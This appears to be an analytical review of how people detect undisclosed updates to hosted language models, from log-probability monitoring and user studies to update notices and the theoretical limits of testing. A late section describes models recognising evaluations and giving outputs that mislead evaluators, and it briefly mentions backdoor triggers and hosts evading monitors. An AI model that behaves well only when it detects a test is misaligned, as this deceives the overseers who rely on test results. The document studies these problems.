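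In another test, smaller changes took more requests to detect. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (IRIS, 2026) applied a betting rule to a service that secretly sent 30% of its requests to a model of a different size from the same family. The rule raised an alarm after about 28 requests on average, and after about eight when every request went to the other model. When only the temperature differed, it raised an alarm within 200 requests in fewer than 1% of trials.

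Leshin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they altered models on their own server. Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and an 8-bit copy each at the next fingerprint, but took 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. At six fingerprints a day, that would take three days and 14,400 requests.

The paper reports no false alarms in these trials, but a few short trials on small models are weak evidence of the rate over a year. The guarantee for e-values also requires each bet to be fair given the results so far. Stability Monitor compares every new fingerprint with the same baseline, so an unusual baseline would make all the later comparisons look suspicious. The paper does not explain how the system allows for this.

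### An endpoint that changed nearly every time

In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues used Stability Monitor to watch the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct at several hosts. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. At DeepInfra, nearly every new fingerprint triggered an alarm.

DeepInfra probably did not update the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues note that a provider may spread requests over different kinds of hardware and software, which can make it hard to distinguish a change from an endpoint that is "always somewhat unstable". If the mix of hardware and software depends on the load, every fingerprint samples a slightly different system. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) therefore uses one measure for differences within a period of testing and another for drift between test runs, and finds that the two can rank the same services differently.

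Project VAIL's *Introducing Stability Arena and The Seven Metrics of Model Hosting* also points out that an endpoint can behave consistently for months and still differ from the developer's own version of the model. For example, a host that had served a quantised copy from the first day would never trigger an alarm.

In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged an endpoint at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is the clearest confirmation of an otherwise unexplained alarm in these field studies, although the switch may have made no practical difference to customers.

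### What an alarm is good for

The main objection to these methods is that they flag harmless changes and cannot identify what changed. Parasail's repair is one example. Another is an alarm at Chutes, where the first tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think the cause was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

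The researchers reply that providers should disclose every systematic change, whatever its cause. Chauvin adds that small changes are fine as long as users learn of them and can check their own applications. The researchers also regard log probability tracking as a first step. It can run all the time at almost no cost, and an alarm can trigger more thorough tests.

This division of work is sensible for most endpoints. A customer whose endpoint changes about once a year could run a full set of regression tests after each alarm, at a tiny fraction of the cost of running them every hour. Waiting for an alarm would save almost nothing at an endpoint like DeepInfra's, where the alarms hardly ever stopped. The full tests also have to run at least once while the endpoint is stable, to provide results for comparison.

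A long period without alarms is weaker evidence than it may seem. All three methods examine only the first token, so they could miss a setting that makes replies end sooner during busy hours. They also can't detect faults in a harness such as Claude Code, because those faults never reach the API. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect. Anthropic's routing fault of 2025 first affected 0.8% of requests, and at that rate 24 hourly readings would have missed it completely 82% of the time. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, it would have affected about four of the 24 readings. Even if the log probabilities in those four had differed by 2 on average, the statistic would have risen only to about 0.3, far below the field study's threshold of 1.0.

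### What providers allow

Monitoring from outside depends on features that providers can withdraw. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues assumed, requesting 16 tokens instead of one would raise the cost of hourly log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. That is still cheap, but the change interrupts monitors until someone adjusts them. Leshin and colleagues had to set the minimum length separately for each endpoint because some models return an empty reply if the limit is too low.

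A provider could also recognise a monitor's requests and answer them from stored results. Chauvin and colleagues consider this risky for the provider, since inconsistencies elsewhere could expose the deception and damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would. A monitor can make such evasion harder by varying its prompts.

Border inputs avoid the need for log probabilities, but in a later search of 131 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on only 78%. Results for the same model can also differ between hosts. The earlier search found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API and none on Amazon Bedrock, after nearly 15,000 requests.

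Reasoning models are harder to monitor because they generate a long chain of reasoning before the visible answer. B3IT can use the first word of the reasoning if the provider shows it. Amazon Bedrock hid the reasoning of two OpenAI open-weight models, so B3IT could not monitor them.

GPT-6 Astra returns no log probabilities and accepts no temperature setting, so log probability tracking is impossible and border inputs lose their main advantage. A method like Stability Monitor's could still work because it compares replies at whatever settings the provider uses, but each check needs hundreds of requests.

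## Whether users notice an update

Few people run hourly tests on the AI systems they use, so most find out about an update from the company's announcement or from the answers they get. Researchers in human-computer interaction judge transparency by what it does for these users. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) describes the ideal as giving people the tools to decide for themselves whether an AI system and its decisions are trustworthy. The information should be honest, suit the user's knowledge, and help explain behaviour the user has seen. By this standard, a company that publishes a full technical record of an update has not been transparent with a customer who can't follow it.

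Users need a reasonably accurate mental model of a system, meaning a picture of what it does and where it fails, to rely on it sensibly. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) argues that transparency efforts should aim to correct flawed mental models rather than repeat what people already know. It also cites the psychologist Donald Norman's observation that mental models are often incomplete and unstable, mix up different parts of a system, and favour simple rules. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) links inaccurate mental models to relying on a system too much or too little, and notes that people tend to keep their existing beliefs.

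An update can make a user's mental model of the system wrong. Users who had learned where the old version failed, like the workers in Bansal and colleagues' game, may keep trusting the new version where it now fails until they realise it has changed.

### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term update opacity for cases where even experts who inspect a model cannot say why its current version gives output $y$ for an input $x$ when the previous version gave $z$. His example is a doctor who enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and accepts its diagnosis. After the developer updates the system, a second patient arrives whose symptoms and history match the first's in every relevant respect, and the system gives a completely different diagnosis. The doctor has to decide which diagnosis to believe, and perhaps whether to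 call the first patient back. The doctor can't assume the newer diagnosis is correct, because it may be a negative flip.

Existing methods of explaining a model's answers don't help users much in noticing an update. One common method highlights the areas of a medical image that most influenced the diagnosis, but it describes only the current version of the model. Hatherley would like explanations that directly compare the versions before and after an update. He warns that these would only approximate what had changed inside the model and could make doctors overconfident.

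A language model's replies vary even when the model stays the same, so a user who gets a different answer has to find out whether the model was updated before asking why the update changed the answer.

Hatherley considers the objection that this holds AI to a double standard. Human experts change their minds without telling their colleagues, and doctors follow clinical guidelines that change for reasons many of them don't know. He agrees that unexplained changes do harm wherever they occur. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent and unexplained changes to the advice on protective equipment left doctors confused and distrustful. But he thinks AI is more worrying. A colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, and a minor update can alter a model's answers far more than a little new knowledge alters a person's. A single model can also influence millions of decisions at once.

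The argument about asking questions works best for systems that output only a label. A chatbot will answer questions about its reply, but the new version has no record of the old version's calculations, so its explanation of why their replies differ would be a guess. The argument about scale also has a counterargument, since a developer can run two versions of a model on thousands of stored cases, which nobody can do with a doctor.

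### Which changes to announce

An obvious remedy is to announce every update. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject this because a stream of trivial notices would overload people and disrupt their work. They want companies to disclose only "materially relevant" changes, meaning those large enough to affect whether people are still justified in relying on the system as they do. The company would measure the system in several ways when it is first deployed and again after each update, and issue a notice if

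$$\Delta(\mathbf{m}(t_0), \mathbf{m}(t_i)) > \epsilon$$

Here $\mathbf{m}(t_0)$ is the list of measurements at deployment, $\mathbf{m}(t_i)$ is the list after update $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a threshold chosen for the use. The distance $\Delta$ can be the sum of the absolute differences.

Ferrario and Hatherley imagine a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on the spot, transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or wait and reassess. After eight months, the hospitals' scanners get new firmware and the developer retrains the model on recent scans. Overall performance improves slightly, but the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley would put a banner in the program, giving the date of the update and warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Tapping it would show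 details and comparisons. They consider a generic changelog entry inadequate because a doctor treating a stroke has no time to read one.

Suppose overall accuracy rises from 0.91 to 0.92, the false alarm rate falls from 0.10 to 0.09, and the share of over-75s recommended for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.42. The distance is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.14, which would trigger a notice at a threshold of 0.05. If the developer had not measured the over-75s separately, the distance would be 0.02 and the doctors would not be notified. The rule therefore has the same weakness as a regression suite, because it depends on someone anticipating which behaviour people rely on.

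Comparing every update with the first version catches small changes that add up, but it would miss an update that restored the original behaviour. The distance would fall back to zero, and doctors who had got used to the version in between would get no notice. Ferrario and Hatherley leave tests with real users to future work.

### Two models that people could not tell apart

Notices would matter less if users could spot updates for themselves. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) tested this in *What Lies Beneath?* with two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. They took the task from Civil War Photo Sleuth, a website where people identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. Given a photograph, the model returns a ranked list of similar faces, and the user searches it for other pictures of the same person.

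With the same settings, the old model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the new one returned 20. The new model also found more of the correct matches and ranked them higher.

The researchers recruited 252 people online and gave each eight searches, with one of the two models chosen at random for each search. From the second search on, participants saw the details of the current and previous searches side by side, including the number of results and the waiting time, and judged whether the same model had produced both. They got 48.9% of the 1,764 comparisons right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

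| | Answered "different" | Answered "same" |
|---|---|---|
| Model had changed | 57.0% | 43.0% |
| Model had not changed | 61.6% | 38.4% |

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that participants were better at identifying changes than at recognising that nothing had changed. But the figures give no sign that participants could identify changes at all. They answered "different" 57% of the time when there had been a change and 62% of the time when there had not, or about 59% overall.

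Participants would probably have done much better by looking only at the number of results, but differences in that number had no significant effect on their answers. Neither did waiting time, which the researchers varied by adding a 12-second delay to some searches. Participants relied on how accurate each search seemed. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of this effect. It reports in one passage that a bigger gap in perceived accuracy made people more likely to detect a change, and in another that it lowered the odds. The first is easier to believe, but the published coefficient is negative, which fits the second.

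Perceived accuracy is a poor clue that the model has changed. Participants rated each search from −100 to 100, and each match they believed they had found raised the rating by about 24 points. Some photographs had no match in the database, which could make either model seem inaccurate. Nearly every search used a different photograph, so differences between photographs could easily hide a change of model.

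The difference between the models was clearer in the pooled ratings than in individual ones. Participants, who did not know which model was which, gave the new one an average rating of 33.6 and the old one 18.3. The published statistics imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 56 points, so someone who rated one search by each model would rate the new model higher only about 58% of the time. A company that collected about 210 ratings of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if none of the raters had noticed an update.

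People who believed the model had changed behaved almost the same as those who didn't. They made about as many comparisons and took about as long. They scrolled through two more results on average, but the p-value was 0.048, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

Actually changing the model had larger effects. With the new model, people spent about 17 seconds less on each search and scrolled through about 12 fewer results. They found 62.6% of the correct matches that the new model listed, compared with 56.1% of those that the old model listed. Mohanty and colleagues call this improvement minimal, but the measure understates how much the new model helped because it ignores correct matches that a model failed to list.

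Eight searches gave participants little time to learn what to expect, so the experiment can't show whether someone who had used the old model for a year would notice its replacement. The researchers' second study involved ten regular users of Civil War Photo Sleuth who already knew the old model. In April 2023 the website added the new model and a button for switching between the two. For two weeks the users kept diaries as they tried both models on ten photographs each. They knew which model was new but not how it differed.

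Users chose the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27, and both for 19. Their theories about the difference conflicted. One user thought the new model was better at matching eyes, ears and mouths, while another preferred the old model for taking in a wider range of features. A third concluded that the new model could read words tagged on the photographs. Two found the old model slower, although both models returned results equally fast. These users knew there had been a change, as they would from a notice that gave no details, but they still could not work out what it was.

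### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Users can also think a model has become worse when it has not changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for evidence of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and get answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can vote for either answer, a tie, or both being bad, and they learn the models' names only after voting.

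The researchers excluded any name that could point to a changing model, keeping dated snapshots and open-weight models. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models between May 2023 and August 2024. Over the whole period, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad". For the same pair of unchanged models, that share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

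Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the pattern with a simple model of a voter. If the answers have perceived quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, and the voter will accept nothing below a standard $r$, then the vote is "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

Suppose a voter would rate the two answers 5 and 7 out of 10. If their standard is 6, they vote for the second answer. If their standard is 8, they vote that both are bad, although they still consider the second answer better. A rising standard should therefore produce more "both are bad" votes without changing which model people prefer.

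The votes from 2024 fit this prediction. Between January and mid-August, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed level to within two points. Its share fell for several months in 2023, but the data include few votes from that time.

The trend might have come from a change in who was voting, or from harder prompts, changes to the website, or hidden changes in how companies served the models. The researchers checked each of these by narrowing the comparison:

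| Votes compared, for the same pair of models | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 points |
| Same voter, active for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Newcomers' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 |
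| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Votes between one change to the web page and the next | 1.03 |

Returning voters became harsher over time, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the rise in harshness. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote, so experience with the website cannot be the only cause. A "voter" here is a network address, which several people may share. The researchers found no evidence that people became harsher just after seeing a strong model.

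The study deals less conclusively with harder prompts than with the other alternative explanations. The voting records contain labels for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty, but not its text. Controlling for these labels hardly reduced the trend, but the measured features of prompts and conversations explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. If unmeasured features biased the trend as strongly as the measured ones, prompts would have to explain about 23% of the variation to account for the whole trend. That figure is high but not absurd, since what people ask clearly affects whether a model can answer it.

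Chen, Zheng and Zhu suspect that people judged the old models more harshly because they had got used to better ones. Across the whole website, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, although by then the average model had an expected score of about 78% against the average model of May 2023. But the models' average strength rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. The votes also don't show whether people had a higher standard or found more flaws because they read more closely.

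About 92% of the votes were cast in 2024, and they come from people interested enough in AI to compare models for free. The study ends in August 2024, so it cannot show whether people's standards kept rising at the same rate after that.

### Complaints as a measuring instrument

A company that tracked the share of "both are bad" votes for each of its models would have wrongly concluded from this data that its models were getting worse. The share rose significantly for 17 of the 18 unchanged models that had enough votes for a separate estimate. Subtracting the monthly drift, estimated from pairs that did not include the model in question, reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

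Anyone who collects ratings can make the same correction by keeping an unchanged model as a reference. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of users who reject the product's answers in an earlier and a later period, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the shares who reject the reference model's answers in the same periods. The change that belongs to the product is

$$(p_2 - p_1) - (u_2 - u_1)$$

If rejections of a product rise from 15% to 24% in five months, while rejections of the reference rise from 16% to 24%, only one point of the product's nine-point rise is left to explain. This correction requires more ratings, because the reference's ratings have sampling error too. When about 20% of answers are rejected, detecting an excess rise of three points with 80% power takes about 5,600 ratings of each system in each period. Without a reference, 2,800 ratings of the product in each period would be enough, but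 the result could be badly wrong.

Users' standards rising by a point or two a month cannot explain a sudden jump in complaints, but such a jump doesn't prove that the model changed. On 7 August 2024, Chatbot Arena's traffic rose from about 5,800 votes a day to 7,500, and the share of "both are bad" votes jumped at the same time. A reference model judged by the same voters on the same days would have helped to show whether the jump came from new voters or a new fault in a model.

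Companies still have reason to take complaints seriously. Those about Claude in 2025 and 2026 proved right, and some faults can be confirmed without a reference to compare against. For example, if a user reports Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, the company can check the answer itself. A reference matters when the complaint is vaguer, such as that the model has got worse.

Public reviews and forum posts lack such a reference. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matches each review of Character AI, a chatbot app many people use for company, to the app version available at the time. This is a sensible way to look for a bad release, but the study does not follow individual users, so a lower rating could come from different reviewers or higher standards. A company can also change a model on its servers without releasing a new app version.

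*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about major releases, finds that people's reactions depend on the circumstances of a release as well as on the model. Users reacted to changes in access and reliability, and some were emotionally attached to the system they knew. An angry post may therefore accurately report an overloaded server or the removal of a favourite older model, but still be weak evidence about the quality of the new model's answers.

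### Showing people what changed

In 2024, votes comparing two answers were much steadier than votes on whether either was good enough. This suggests letting users compare the old and new versions directly. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tried this with a simple computer game. An agent moved around a grid, earning points for blue and green balls and losing points for red balls, lava and wasted steps.

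Each participant watched the agent play and corrected its moves. The software then picked the replacement that agreed best with the corrections from a set of agents trained in advance. This happened five times. The replacement could be worse than the old agent, and the researchers told participants so. They analysed 280 people in four groups:

| Group | What participants saw after each update |
|---|---|
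| Control | A text notice, after which the new agent took over automatically |
| Same board | Both agents playing on the board that the participant had just corrected |
| Random board | Both agents playing on a board chosen at random |
| Salient contrast | Both agents playing on the board where their scores differed most |

The last three groups could accept the new agent or keep the old one. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen agent had the better average score over 18 boards. The salient-contrast group chose correctly most often. The difference was greatest when the update had made the agent worse, with 72.7% of that group's choices correct, compared with 42.0% in the same-board group. People who saw the same board were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, but this was often a poor guide to its performance on the others.

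The final agents reflected these choices, averaging scores of 9.77 in the salient-contrast group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group. At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing a round themselves or letting the agent play. The salient-contrast group chose the agent most often, though its lead over the same-board and control groups was not quite significant. It was also the only group in which people who trusted their agent had significantly better agents than those who didn't.

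The control group is a poor test of how well a notice works, because its members could not refuse an update. About 65% of their updates improved the agent across the boards, so accepting everything was right that often but never stopped a harmful update. Comparing the three demonstrations with each other is fairer. The p-values for that comparison are probably too small, since the researchers seem to have treated each person's repeated choices as independent, but that is unlikely to explain a 30-point gap.

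Satisfaction was a poor guide to which demonstration worked. The three groups that saw a demonstration were about equally satisfied with it overall, and the same-board group rated theirs highest for showing how their corrections had changed the agent. A company that chose a demonstration based on what its customers liked could easily pick one that hides a decline.

The method would be harder to apply to a chatbot than to the game, where the researchers could calculate every score and find the most revealing board. A company has no such score for most conversations, although tools such as Model ChangeLists and Hodoscope can suggest where two versions differ. A single striking example can also mislead, because the version that is worse on average may be better in the case where the two differ most.

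No study described here compares a demonstration, a notice and a changelog under equal conditions. The evidence for notices is mixed. Solomon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pareek and colleagues in which merely telling people that a model had been updated helped restore their trust after the model had failed. They also cite research from 2020 showing that users often keep trusting a model when an update makes it worse. Restoring trust is useful only if the new version is trustworthy, and the diary study suggests that a notice without details leaves people unsure what changed.

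Of the ways to correct ordinary users' expectations, changelogs have the least evidence behind them. Hatherley doubts that even detailed "update cards" would help doctors much, because the cards describe a model in general and a doctor needs to understand a particular answer. The cards also become impractical if a company updates its model every other day. Changelogs are more useful to outside observers, who need to know when an update happened.

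The evidence probably best supports giving most users a short, specific notice that leads to a few well-chosen comparisons, similar to the banner Ferrario and Hatherley propose. The evidence for demonstrations is the weakest part of this case because it comes from one simple game. Users could also compare the old and new models on their own work if companies kept established models available during a transition, as *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* recommends where possible.

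## What tests of outputs cannot establish

Comparing an old and a new version of an AI system on a few hundred tasks shows only how each behaves on those tasks. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of tests of its outputs, there is another machine that would give the same results on those tests but behave differently on some other test.

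### A lock with an untried code

Two boxes look the same, each with ten number keys and a red light. If someone resets the first box and enters 7391, its light turns green. The second box's light stays red whatever anyone presses. A tester who tries 9,999 of the 10,000 four-digit codes on both boxes may find no difference, because only 7391 distinguishes them.

If all 10,000 four-digit codes leave the light red, we still can't tell whether the box has no code or a five-digit one. Moore's result also applies to machines without a secret code. For any finite list of tests, an engineer could design a machine that matches the original for as many inputs as the longest test contains and then behaves differently.

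Ordinary software has faults of this kind. Peleska (2008), in a tutorial on the theory of testing, gives the example of a counter overflow, which happens when a stored count grows too large for its allotted space. Short tests never run long enough to trigger it. Claude Code's caching bug of March 2026 likewise appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Researchers have also trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

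A language model has far more possible inputs than the box. But Moore's theorem shows only that an update could make changes that tests miss, and it gives no reason to think that most updates do. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to shift a model's behaviour on many prompts at once, which is why Chauvin and colleagues could detect changes using just the letter "x" as a prompt.

### What a known size makes possible

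Testing can be conclusive if the tester knows the maximum number of states, or distinct internal conditions, the machine could have. The box with the code 7391 needs five states: no correct digits so far, one, two, three, and open.

Suppose the tester knows that a box has at most five states. If its light can turn green, the shortest sequence that turns it green never passes through the same state twice, since the presses in between would be wasted, so it has at most four presses. A tester who tries all 10,000 four-digit codes and never sees a green light has therefore proved that no code turns the light green. If the box might have six states, the proof requires trying 100,000 codes, and each additional possible state multiplies that number by ten.

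Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, extended this kind of guarantee to machines that do more than open. Chow, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, wanted to check a program's design against the correct version, which nobody had yet written down in full. If the design has $n$ states and the correct version has at most $m$, the tester needs the sequences

$$P \cdot \left(W \cup XW \cup X^2W \cup \dots \cup X^{m-n}W\right)$$

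Here $P$ is a set of input sequences that together reach every state of the design and try every input in each state. $X$ is the set of single inputs, so $X^2$ contains every pair of inputs, and so on. $W$ is a set of input sequences whose outputs distinguish the design's states. Each test joins a sequence from $P$ to one from the bracket. Chow proved that if the design and the correct version respond alike to all these tests, they respond alike to every possible input sequence.

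The sequences in $W$ are meant to catch what Chow calls transfer errors, in which a machine gives the right output but moves into the wrong state. A tester who tried every input once in every state and checked only the immediate output could miss such an error, because its effects appear later. Much of the harm from the Claude Code bug also appeared in later turns.

Chow tried the method by hand on three designs. A graphics program with seven states and 18 inputs needed about 400 test sequences, which exposed eight errors. A process-control module with five states and four inputs needed 48, which exposed a subtle error that simpler methods could have missed. Part of a telephone-switching system, reduced to 11 states and five inputs, needed 135, but Chow checked only a few of them.

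In all three trials Chow assumed that the correct version had no more states than the design. Allowing for extra states multiplies the number of sequences by up to $1 + |X| + |X|^2 + \dots + |X|^{m-n}$, where $|X|$ is the number of inputs. Applying this to two of Chow's examples gives roughly:

| Extra states allowed | Process control, 4 inputs | Graphics, 18 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 400 |
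| 1 | 240 | 7,600 |
| 2 | 1,008 | 137,000 |
| 3 | 4,080 | 2.5 million |
| 10 | 67 million | about $1.5 \times 10^{15}$ |

Some of these sequences overlap, so the tester would need somewhat fewer, but the number would grow just as steeply. The tester also has to guess $m$, which Chow leaves to human judgement. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

Any real computer has a limited number of states because its memory is finite, but Peleska points out that this limit is far too large to be useful in practice. One gigabyte of memory can be in $2^{8,000,000,000}$ different states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. The theorem also assumes that a machine always responds the same way to the same sequence of inputs, which a language model at temperature 1 does not do.

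Chow handles large machines by grouping related inputs and treating each group as a single input. Regression tests for language models do this informally when a few examples stand for a whole class of requests. This works only if the system handles every input in a group the same way, and language models often don't. *First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, cites a finding that reasoning models' scores can drop by up to 65% when researchers rephrase the questions.

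### No failures in a thousand tests

Without a bound on the machine's size, a tester can still make a statistical claim. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction $p$ of requests. The chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the 95% level, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

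By the statistical rule of three, a system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still fail on as many as 0.3% of requests, or 3,000 in a million, at 95% confidence. Showing at the same confidence level that it fails less than once in a million requests would take about three million tests without a failure.

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. But tests can find no failures before or after an update even if the rate has changed greatly. Suppose an update raises the rate of some dangerous reply from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. A suite of 1,000 tests would have a 37% chance of producing no such replies from the new version. On a service with a million requests a day, the number of dangerous replies would rise from about ten a day to 1,000.

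The bound holds only if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the requests in real use. For example, if a lock opens with one of 10,000 codes and a tester enters 1,000 codes at random without opening it, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of codes that work. This bound is correct for random codes, since the true share is 0.01%, but it does not apply to a burglar who knows the code and can open the lock every time.

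Test suites also omit some kinds of requests. Suppose 2% of a company's traffic is of a kind its suite doesn't contain, such as questions in a language none of the testers speak. After 1,000 tests on the rest without a failure, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, because every request of the untested kind might fail. A suite can also overstate how well a model does on the requests it covers. Bengio and colleagues warn that evaluation questions sometimes get into a model's training data, which inflates its scores.

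### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only whether a reply was bad does not show how likely a bad reply was. A prompt that got a safe reply may have had a one in 50 chance of getting a dangerous one, or a one in a billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these chances to predict failures that have not happened yet. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Claude models.

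They call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most prompts have a very low one, and most of the danger comes from the few with the highest. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one prompt in $n$ reaches, the researchers found that it often follows a regular pattern as $n$ grows:

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\beta}$$

The constants $C$ and $\beta$ depend on the model and the behaviour. The researchers estimate them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, after taking logarithms twice, and then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

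For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a $10^{-6}$ probability of eliciting the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a $10^{-4}$ probability. This tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have roughly a 1.7% chance of producing the behaviour, though a tester who tried 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing.

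The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all intended to get instructions for making it. They then used small sets of prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger sets. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of models and sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of only the ten with the highest elicitation probabilities, underestimated the true value 72% of the time.

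The average error was a factor of about 50 ($10^{1.7}$). If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were typically wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error of that size could be harmless. However, if a service answered billions of requests and the forecast was one in a billion when the truth was one in a million, the behaviour would occur thousands of times rather than a few.

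Low probabilities also add up across prompts. If 500,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous reply, the chance of at least one such reply is more than 99%, even though no single prompt would worry a tester. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk from 1,000 prompts, with an average error of a factor of 20.

The forecasts for the dangerous substances mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, which a developer can calculate in a single pass through the model. An outside observer usually has to estimate elicitation probabilities from repeated replies. The researchers tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained a key word. The average error was only a factor of 1.5. But sending 900 prompts 100 times each takes 90,000 requests, as many as sending 90,000 different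 prompts once. The method saves few requests for an observer who sees only text, unless the observer can stop sampling early on prompts that look harmless, as the researchers suggest.

Like the rule of three, the method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's replies, and they tested forecasts over a range of at most three orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work for billions of requests, but checking this would be too expensive.

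Forecasting also relies on near misses, which some failures don't produce. Every wrong code for the lock has an elicitation probability of exactly zero, so there is no trend to extend to the right code. The forecasts therefore partly solve the problem raised by the rule of three, for behaviour that becomes gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, but they can't overcome the limit set by Moore's theorem.

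### Systems that can recognise a test

A capable language model may be able to tell from a prompt that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. The discussion so far has assumed that testing does not affect the behaviour being measured. A host that handles auditors' requests differently from other requests poses a similar problem, but in that case the host's software, not the model, identifies the tests.

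Bengio and colleagues report that a few studies have documented models recognising that they were being evaluated and producing outputs that misled the evaluators about the models' abilities or training objectives. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and they consider its implications for real use very uncertain.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an ROC AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The model could often recognise a test when asked, but this does not show that it would consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an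 automated audit.

The possible effect on a test result is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction $a$ of the tests and always behaves well on those, while on the others it behaves as it would in real use. Only the unrecognised tests are then informative, and the rule of three becomes

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-a)}$$

With 1,000 clean tests, the bound rises only from 0.30% to 0.34% when $a$ is 13%. It rises to 3% when $a$ is 90%, and if the model recognises every test, a clean result provides no evidence about its behaviour in real use. The 13% includes only recognition that the model wrote down. It could also have recognised tests without mentioning it, so 13% may be too low a value to use in the formula.

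An evaluator can make it harder for a system to recognise a test by building the test from real requests, or by examining replies from the live service. If a system scores better on a safety test after an update, it may have become safer or it may have become better at recognising the test, and the score does not show which.

### Opening the box

One response to these limits is to give auditors access to more than outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send prompts must find failures largely by trial and error, and often can't explain the failures they find. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how changing each token would affect the probability of a harmful reply, and use this to search for prompts that produce one.

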